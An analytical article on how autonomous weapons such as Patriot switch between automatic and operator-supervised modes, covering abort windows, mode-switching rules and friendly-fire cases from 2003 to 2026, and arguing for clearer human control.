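The Department of Defense requirement to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" takes effect before a weapon reaches its time or area limits. If a drone has 40 seconds of permitted time left and is 60 seconds from its target, it can't finish in time, so it should stop or ask the operator for input. If nobody answers, the drone has not obtained input and has to terminate the engagement.

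The swarm should also return control to the operator when the tank formation scatters. Just Security adds that if the swarm searched for the tanks anyway and broke the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible. If an operator had to select the tanks again, a person would at least have decided on the new attack.

When the link returns after, for example, 30 seconds without a picture, the operator may find the drone in a different place and diving at a vehicle. An abort command should work immediately, but steering should stay disabled until the operator has seen the drone's position, target and current mode and has accepted control. Otherwise, an operator who is still pushing the joystick from before the loss could turn the drone the wrong way.

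When a battery loses all contact with its headquarters, the Army calls it "autonomous", whatever mode its weapons are in. Its commander takes full responsibility for its fire until contact returns. The battery should then ask which orders it missed before it fires again, since someone may have cancelled a scheduled change to "weapons free".

### Changing the mode, stopping fire and stopping a missile

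A crew that sees its system attacking the wrong aircraft has to stop the missile already in the air and keep the others from launching. These actions require different commands, several of which have similar names.

| Command | What it stops | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Change to semi-autonomous mode | Launches without an operator's order | Crew should assume they continue |
| Engage hold | Automatic engagement of one specified track | Continue |
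| Cease fire | The firing sequence against a designated target | Continue |
| Hold fire | Firing, in an emergency | Crew must stop them from intercepting, if technically possible |

"Cease fire" is the easiest order to misuse because it sounds like an order to stop everything. The U.S. Army normally uses it to keep two weapons from attacking the same target, and it lets a missile already in flight continue. If a missile is chasing a friendly jet, the right order is "hold fire", which exists mainly to protect friendly aircraft and to avoid hitting neutral ones.

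"Weapons hold" adds to the confusion. It is a weapons control status that limits what a unit may fire at from then on, not an order to stop a missile.

If a Patriot system in automatic mode launches at a friendly jet, the crew should first order "hold fire", because the missile in flight is the most urgent danger. The crew should then correct the jet's identity or put an engage hold on its track. Otherwise, the system may engage the jet again once the hold-fire order is lifted, because it is still in automatic mode and still has the wrong identity for the track. Changing to semi-automatic mode protects other aircraft that the software may have misidentified in the same way.

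The words "if technically possible" also matter. Nobody can recall a shell, and a missile that takes no commands after launch is no different.

### The abort window

The abort window is the time between launch and impact in which an operator can still stop an attack. Part of the flight is no use for this, because the operator needs time to react:

abort window = flight time − (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit)

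The figures here are illustrative. The interceptor averages 800 metres a second and the attack drone 25. The operator takes three seconds to notice that something is wrong and four more to decide what to do, and the command reaches the weapon and takes effect one second later.

| Shot | Flight time | Reaction time | Abort window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor at a target 8 km away | 10 s | 8 s | 2 s |
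| Interceptor at a target 4 km away | 5 s | 8 s | None |
| Interceptor at 8 km, if headquarters needs 10 s to consent | 10 s | 18 s | None |
| Attack drone at a target 5 km away | 200 s | 8 s | 192 s |

In the 8 km shot, the operator can stop the missile only if the sign of a problem appears within two seconds of launch. If the track starts returning a friendly identification signal after three seconds, the abort command takes effect at 11 seconds, one second after impact. For any target closer than 6.4 km, the flight takes less than the eight seconds the operator needs, so the operator effectively cannot recall the missile after launch and can only prevent the next shot.

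Requiring consent from headquarters removes the window, which is a strong reason to let the crew stop a shot without asking. Better displays can also lengthen the window. For example, an alarm might cut the noticing time from three seconds to one. If the crew has also agreed beforehand to abort whenever it sounds, deciding takes one second instead of four, and the window for the 8 km shot grows from two seconds to seven.

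Transmission time depends on which channel still works. The Army plans for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and fire control orders may go electronically or by voice. If the data link fails and a spoken order takes five seconds to reach the console and take effect, the original two-second window disappears. A commander should calculate the window for the slowest channel the crew may have to use.

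If jamming cuts the drone's link 500 metres from the target, an abort command has to arrive at least 20 seconds before impact, which shortens the window for aborting from 192 seconds to 172. The operator still has time to look at the target again, unlike the crew of a short-range interceptor.

### Who may start the switch

*A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) covers 38 papers on robots that can move around and handle objects. It distinguishes systems by whether only the human, only the machine, or either may change the level of autonomy during a task.

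If only the operator can change the weapon's mode, it never changes unexpectedly. But the operator then has to notice when a change is needed, and people who supervise automation for long periods often miss problems.

A machine can respond to a failed camera or an expired time limit at once. One excavator in the review can signal an operator for help when its chance of success falls, and a drone could do the same when its confidence that it is following the selected vehicle drops too low. However, a machine can respond only to what it measures, and it would not detect a telephone call from the tower about a lost aircraft. If only the machine could switch modes, the weapon would also be hard to call operator-supervised, since the American definition requires that operators be able to step in and end an engagement.

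Letting either the operator or the software start a switch covers more problems, but one may undo the other's switch. For example, an operator might return a gun to semi-autonomous mode because a helicopter is coming, and the software might then switch it back to automatic because of the number of incoming drones.

When the operator and the weapon's control system request different modes, the request for less autonomy should take priority, and only a person should be able to order more. Always following the human's request would protect the helicopter, but it would also let an operator keep the gun in automatic mode after its camera had failed.

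Under this rule, a false fault report during a large raid could leave the crew approving shots by hand against more drones than it can handle. An enemy might cause such a report by dazzling a camera. The commander should decide beforehand which faults return control to the crew and which only sound an alarm. Control should always return when the weapon reaches a limit of area or time, because the commander has not authorised automatic fire beyond it.

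### Experiments with robots

The closest controlled experiments on these switches involve unarmed robots. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, ran one with a simulated robot and one with a real robot, both based on disaster response. The robot could drive itself or an operator could drive it remotely. In some conditions only the operator could switch between the two, while in others software that measured how well the task was going could also switch.

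Operators navigated better when they could choose the robot's mode than when it stayed in a single mode, such as remote control. With the simulated robot, shared switching improved navigation further, reduced the operators' workload, and improved their performance on a second task, mentally rotating three-dimensional objects.

In the experiment with the real robot, the software did not account for enough of the task's context, and it sometimes conflicted with operators over control. Chiou and colleagues had found in earlier research that operators switched modes because the situation called for it, because performance was getting worse, or because they preferred one mode. Preference is a poor reason to put a weapon in automatic mode, so a mode order should require the crew to record why they switched.

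*An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 16 people aged 21 to 37, none with motor impairments, drove a robotic wheelchair through obstacle courses while doing a second task on a tablet, meant to distract them. At its three levels of help, the wheelchair obeyed the joystick exactly, blocked commands that would cause a collision, or blended the person's steering with its own.

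Participants could request more or less help at any time, and the software could also change the level of help based on the distance to obstacles. The participant's request always took priority, and a sound marked each change. There were 1,044 change requests from participants and software combined, an average of 10.8 per trial.

The researchers then trained models to predict these changes. The most useful data described the interaction between person and machine, such as the difference between the person's steering and what the software would have done. Adding data about the surroundings improved the predictions only slightly.

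A weapon could return to semi-autonomous mode when operators frequently stop its automatic engagements. If they have stopped three of the last ten, for example, they are rejecting the software's decisions often enough to justify the switch. But a crew that has stopped none may not be watching closely, so a lack of interventions doesn't show that the crew agrees with those decisions.

The conflict over control also seems likely to occur with weapons, because it arises whenever two parties can change the same setting for different reasons. The measured benefits are harder to apply. These robots had to get around obstacles, while a weapon in automatic mode chooses what to destroy. A wheelchair driver can usually correct a bad turn, but a crew may have only two seconds to correct a bad launch. An enemy may also try to deceive a weapon, and nobody was trying to deceive the wheelchair. The results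 support giving crews a way to switch modes and testing it with them, but they don't show that software should be allowed to switch a weapon into automatic mode.

Contreras and colleagues found that researchers working on mobile robots with arms often ignored communication delays or didn't measure them. A switching method that works well over a laboratory network could leave the operator of a distant drone reacting to outdated images.

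### How long people need to take over

An operator can take control by pressing a button, but understanding the situation takes longer. Someone who has been watching an automatic air-defence system has to work out which tracks matter, what the system has already fired at and what it was about to do. The wheelchair experiment provides little evidence about this delay because participants were steering at every level of help.

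The time an operator needs to understand the situation when control returns varies from person to person, and also depends on the number of tracks and how closely the operator has been following them. A commander can measure it in exercises by handing over control without warning and timing how long the operator takes to correctly point out the friendly tracks and the most urgent threat. Repeating the drill at the end of a long shift would show how much longer a tired operator takes.

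The result may be too optimistic, because a crew in an exercise expects something to happen and may watch more closely than it would on a quiet night.

The mode order should allow for the slowest operator rather than the average one. If the slowest member of a crew needs 20 seconds to understand the situation and a fast missile leaves only 15 seconds to decide, returning control when the missile appears is useless. The crew should take control back during a lull, or take back only some decisions, such as those about aircraft, while defense against ballistic missiles stays in automatic mode.

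Crews can prepare for a handover they know is coming. If automatic mode has a ten-minute limit, the system should warn the crew at nine minutes so that they can study the tracks before they have to select among them. If a sudden fault forces a handover, the display should first show the tracks that need a decision soonest.

### Preventing repeated switching

A weapon that changes mode whenever a measurement crosses a single threshold may switch back and forth as the measurement rises and falls. Engineers prevent this by setting one threshold for switching modes as the measurement rises and a lower one for switching back as it falls. Between the two thresholds, the weapon stays in its current mode.

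The wheelchair gave more help when an obstacle was closer than 0.65 metres and less when the nearest one was more than 0.75 metres away, provided that the distance had stayed past the threshold for more than three seconds. A driver 0.7 metres from a wall kept the same level of help. Miller and colleagues report that they chose these values by trial.

The invented base could use the number of approaching hostile drones. Suppose its crew can deal with seven at a time. The crew switches the guns to automatic at eight or more, and back to semi-autonomous at four or fewer, which leaves it some spare capacity if more drones arrive. The guns must also stay in each mode for at least 90 seconds. They have been in semi-autonomous mode for hours when a raid begins, and the count then changes every 20 seconds:

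| Time (s) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drones | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Different rules give very different results for the same raid:

| Rule | Mode changes | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold: automatic at eight or more, otherwise semi-autonomous | 6 | 60 s |
| Two thresholds: up at eight, down at four | 4 | 120 s |
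| Two thresholds and at least 90 s in each mode | 2 | 140 s |

With one threshold, the guns change mode at 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 seconds. Two thresholds prevent the changes at 40 and 60 seconds, but the count still drops to four at 80 seconds, before the next wave arrives. The minimum time keeps the guns from changing mode during that gap, and they return to semi-autonomous mode at 160 seconds.

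The steadier rule keeps the guns in automatic fire for 80 seconds longer than the single threshold does. During that time, the hold volumes and limits on target type have to protect anyone the software misidentifies. The single threshold gives the crew more total time in control, but during the raid it returns the guns to semi-autonomous mode for only 20 seconds at a time. An operator who needs 20 seconds to understand the situation would lose control again before having time to act.

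A minimum time in a mode can be dangerous if no one can override it. Suppose a new wave appears 20 seconds after the guns return to semi-autonomous mode, with 70 seconds of the minimum left. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover 3.5 km in that time. Anyone whom the mode order allows to switch the guns to automatic should be able to do it before the minimum time ends.

The thresholds and the minimum time should apply only to changes based on workload. If a helicopter enters the firing area five seconds after the switch to automatic, any operator must be able to switch back immediately. The guns should then stay in semi-autonomous mode, whatever the drone count, until the commander gives a new order.

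An operator who loses steering control of a drone because of an unreliable radio link should regain it only once the link has stabilized. For example, the operator might lose control when the delay exceeds half a second, and regain it only after the delay has stayed below a fifth of a second for ten seconds. Contreras and colleagues suggest letting a robot's onboard software take over when delays are long. On an armed drone, that software should only carry out the response the crew chose before takeoff. Otherwise, a poor connection could repeatedly let the drone select its own targets.

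## Patriot's 2003 friendly-fire shootings and other mode errors

A mode error happens when people act as though a weapon is in one mode while it is in another. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an officer ordered Patriot batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them to fire. The batteries were in an automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18.

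Another Patriot crew had already shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in that war, so almost one in five hit a friendly aircraft.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what happened next:

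1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
2. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them.
3. The system sent the aircraft an electronic challenge and got no reply.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.
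5. The missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet.

Several safeguards had failed before the symbol appeared. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The software's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known Iraqi threat.

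The battery was also short of information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. According to the inquiry, a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

The Ministry of Defence described this battery as operating "autonomously", and FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it was in "autonomous mode". Both meant that the battery lacked its usual link to headquarters, not that the computer had fired by itself.

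The British summary doesn't give the engagement mode, but its statement that the crew launched the missile suggests semi-automatic mode. Hawley implies that the system was in automatic mode, since he writes that a change made after the shooting allowed it to "remain" in that mode.

The mode may have made little difference, because an operator asked to approve the shot would have seen the same symbol and had the same training as one who had a minute to stop it. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry found that the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The case is therefore stronger evidence of misidentification and misplaced trust than of a mode error.

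The American and British investigations emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command officials said the failure of the aircraft's transponder led Patriot to misidentify it. The British inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how its crews used it.

### The F-18

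After the Tornado's loss, batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. A launcher on standby can't fire, so Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" at each target before the system engaged it.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer managing the air battle from the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles or forgot in the rush.

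| Moment | Actual state | What the tactical director apparently believed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the false track | Automatic mode, launchers on standby | Nothing will launch without another order |
| The track appears | The system has a target but no launcher it can use | There is time to prepare first and decide afterwards |
| Launchers go to ready | The first available launcher fires | The launchers are waiting for an order to fire |

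There was no ballistic missile. As the interceptor approached the place where the target should have been, it switched on its seeker, which found the F-18 instead. The launch crew had fired at what their screens showed as a ballistic missile, and Hawley doubts that they ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. The board thought the evidence available at the time justified stopping it. This view has some merit, since a supervisor in automatic mode is there to stop bad shots.

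Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and attributes the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. Before the missile arrived, the tactical director would have had to realise that a launch had begun by mistake and that the track was false. Investigators who know the track was false can find the clues much more easily. A reprimand also leaves the settings unchanged, so they could mislead the next tactical director in the same way.

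### Why standby was a poor substitute for changing the mode

The launcher setting and the engagement mode together determine what happens when a target appears:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing launches | A missile launches if an operator orders it |
| Automatic | Nothing launches | A missile launches unless an operator stops it |

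While the launchers are on standby, nothing launches in either mode, so operators can't tell from the weapon's behaviour which mode it is in. The difference appears only when someone brings the launchers to ready, which may be too late to prevent an unintended launch.

In semi-automatic mode, a crew can get its launchers ready and still decline to fire. But with the batteries in automatic mode and the launchers on standby, the order to get ready was also an order to fire, although it wasn't worded as one.

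Bringing the launchers to ready doesn't approve any particular target. If the screen shows three tracks that the system may engage automatically and the tactical director has checked only one, the system can fire at all three once the launchers are ready.

Commanders had a reason to keep the automatic mode. Even Hawley accepts its use against ballistic missiles. Standby was meant to allow a human check followed by a fast automatic response. That could have worked if everyone had understood the order to ready the launchers as permission to fire, and if no one had given it before checking every eligible track. If the tactical director wanted only to prepare, the safe sequence was to switch the batteries to semi-automatic mode before readying the launchers.

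### Hawley's explanation

Hawley thinks the Army gave an all-or-nothing automatic mode to crews who trusted it too much and didn't understand it well enough. That design helps explain why commanders who wanted to recheck targets before firing improvised by putting the launchers on standby.

He traces the excessive trust to the 1991 Gulf War. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft when crews used automatic mode, but no friendly aircraft were shot down, and the Army came home very pleased with Patriot. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. By 2003, it held that crews should trust the system without question.

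The British inquiry supports him on this point. It found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

Hawley also considered the training the wrong kind. It aimed to get crews certified for duty, and the Army's own board criticised its emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew that has practised only standard engagements can respond as poorly as the software to something unexpected, such as the false track that led to the F-18's loss.

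The remaining problem was keeping crews alert. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley calls it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for that long.

Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper and the shootings appeared to prove him right. Hawley himself says that a technical specialist on the investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. His explanation is most convincing on trust and training, where the British inquiry independently reached the same conclusion. His explanation doesn't account for the Tornado's faulty equipment or the radar interference, although better-prepared crews might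 have coped with both.

### Whether a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic

An operator-supervised weapon is safer than a fully autonomous one only if the operator stops some of its mistakes, which requires noticing a bad engagement, recognising it as bad and acting in time. Hawley argues that an inadequately trained crew can't do this reliably, so the system behaves much as it would with nobody at the console.

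If a crew notices half of the system's wrong engagements, correctly judges half of those to be wrong, and acts in time on four-fifths of the ones it judges wrong, it stops 20 out of every 100. The other 80 go ahead as they would in a fully autonomous system, even though the crew has a working stop button and every official description of the weapon calls it supervised.

For roughly 20 years, American rules had required such systems to operate under "positive human control", a term Hawley says nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the console. He also doubts that more training would fully solve the problem, and is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

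A direct test would add false tracks and friendly aircraft to exercises and compare how many wrong engagements well-trained and poorly trained crews stop. The nearest published study, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), relies on soldiers' opinions. In interviews, 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators ranked eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with eight being the most harmful.

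An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9, which fits Hawley's emphasis on expertise. Insufficient awareness of the system's mode averaged 4.3, and automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's recommendations uncritically, averaged only 3.0.

Most of the soldiers weren't very worried about automation bias, because their training stressed how severe its consequences could be. This may mean the Army's corrections had worked. But people who trust a system too much are unlikely to know it, and the Army's specialist air-defence technicians were more concerned about automation bias than the other soldiers. Drzymala and colleagues suspected that knowing the system better made people more aware of the danger, though their groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

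Soldiers also disagreed about mode awareness. Some dismissed the problem because training covered it, while others warned that losing track of the mode could damage the system or lead to a friendly-fire shooting. For example, an operator might change mode to adjust a setting and forget to change back.

The study also describes a training gap that would be hard to close. Deployed Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time, but they seldom monitor the system for long periods at home, so they get little practice at staying alert before they deploy.

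Hawley reports more direct evidence from Army tests of Patriot software upgrades. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced something they hadn't trained for. He gives no numbers, so readers can't tell from the tests how much difference training makes. The evidence supports a weaker claim than his, namely that poor training makes supervision unreliable. Nobody appears to have measured the difference between having a poorly trained crew and having no crew.

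### The corrections and what they cost

The Army changed Patriot's chain of command and control to give firing decisions more oversight. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's identification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong.

But when he wrote in 2017, training was not substantially longer, and the Army had added most of the new material to existing courses. It still moved soldiers out of hands-on jobs before they became truly proficient. Keeping them in those jobs longer would mean changing how the Army manages careers, which is harder than adding material to a course.

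Extra checks take time, and how much that matters depends on the target. A ten-second check would have taken a sixth of the minute available to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. In the earlier example of a ship attacked by a fast missile, it would take two-thirds of the crew's remaining 15 seconds.

In the most drastic correction, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to engage targets, which in effect took it out of combat. This protected friendly aircraft but left the people Patriot was supposed to defend exposed. Patriot launched no more missiles during the invasion, and according to Hawley, it was luck that it faced no more Iraqi ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force 14 years later.

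Some of the British corrections didn't slow down air defence. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every kind of failure in that equipment. With either measure, the crew would probably have known about the fault and could have followed the procedures for returning without working identification.

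### USS Vincennes

Requiring a human to decide whether to fire doesn't prevent this kind of disaster. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain authorised them to fire.

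The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but people under pressure had misread or misreported the data. With the F-18, Patriot produced a false track and the people supervising it failed to stop the shot. Requiring an operator to approve each launch might have saved the F-18, but the airliner's passengers died even though people made the decision to fire.

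The remedies also differ. The Vincennes crew needed a clearer display of the aircraft's altitude and someone assigned to look for evidence that it wasn't attacking. A clearer display of the mode wouldn't have helped them, because they knew that they were deciding whether to fire.

### Friendly-fire cases from 2024 to 2026

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* described the shootdown as all the more puzzling because the ship had far more advanced sensors and networks than Vincennes. Investigators later found that some of that equipment had been failing for weeks.

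The investigation blamed the captain's decision to fire, but published accounts of it don't give the mode of the ship's Aegis system, so the case can't be counted as an error of automatic mode. The crew was still wrong about the state of its equipment, much as the tactical director was about the batteries in 2003. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch didn't know that the system for identifying friendly aircraft wasn't working. If they took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence that a track was hostile, the failure made friendly jets look more likely to be hostile.

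Other sources of information were also weak that night. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead had equipment trouble. The crew had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days, so it had little recent practice with the ships and aircraft around it.

Investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025). Hawley made the same criticism of Patriot crews. People can therefore trust a machine too much even when they decide to fire themselves.

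A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times. TWZ reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The cruiser had fired its two missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late to prevent the second. But the cruiser had also targeted a third jet, and only the crew's decision not to fire protected that one.

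U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning colleagues didn't challenge the mistake strongly enough. The Navy has since introduced 15 training initiatives. It also found that the problem identifying friendly aircraft affected other ships, so retraining one crew would not have been enough.

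The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 provides even less evidence about modes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people familiar with the case who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter, rather than ground-based missiles, was responsible. A former pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. That is an inference, and no inquiry findings appear to be public.

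On December 4, 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command has preliminarily attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" but has not described that aircraft's weapon or its settings. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything directly hit the jet.

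The Pentagon plans to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting," according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Anyone searching for past cases will need both terms. Neither term distinguishes a crew that misidentified an aircraft from a crew that didn't know its weapon would fire. A useful incident report would record the weapon's mode, who set it, and which mode each person involved believed the weapon was in.

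### Warning signs for a reviewer

An order is ambiguous if the same words have different effects in different modes. In semi-automatic mode, following the order "Bring your launchers to ready" prepares a battery to fire, but in automatic mode it can launch a missile. A reviewer can separately read each standard order to a battalion officer, a battery officer and a console operator, and ask each what the weapon will do next. If their answers differ, the order needs new wording. An order that can lead to a launch should include the word "fire".

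Everyone who can give or carry out an order that affects firing should be able to see the current mode. Hawley doesn't say what the tactical director's console showed in 2003. Without a display, an officer supervising four batteries, each with two modes and two launcher settings, has to remember which of 256 combinations applies. The same display should show whether the identification equipment and data links are working, since the Gettysburg's crew erred by assuming they were.

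Informal workarounds suggest that the weapon lacks a setting its users need. Putting launchers on standby showed that commanders wanted to consent before an automatic engagement, but Patriot gave them no good way to do so. A reviewer who finds such a practice should ask whether anyone has tested it. Adding launcher status doubles the eight Patriot states counted earlier to 16 and raises the number of possible changes between them from 56 to 240, including the one that led to the F-18 pilot's death.

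Crews also need to practise changing the mode. A realistic drill could start with the batteries in automatic mode and the launchers on standby, several hours into a shift, and then put a false ballistic missile track on the screen without warning. The tactical director passes by checking the mode before giving any order about the launchers. If the director readies the launchers first, the exercise should record a launch, even if the crew meant only to prepare.
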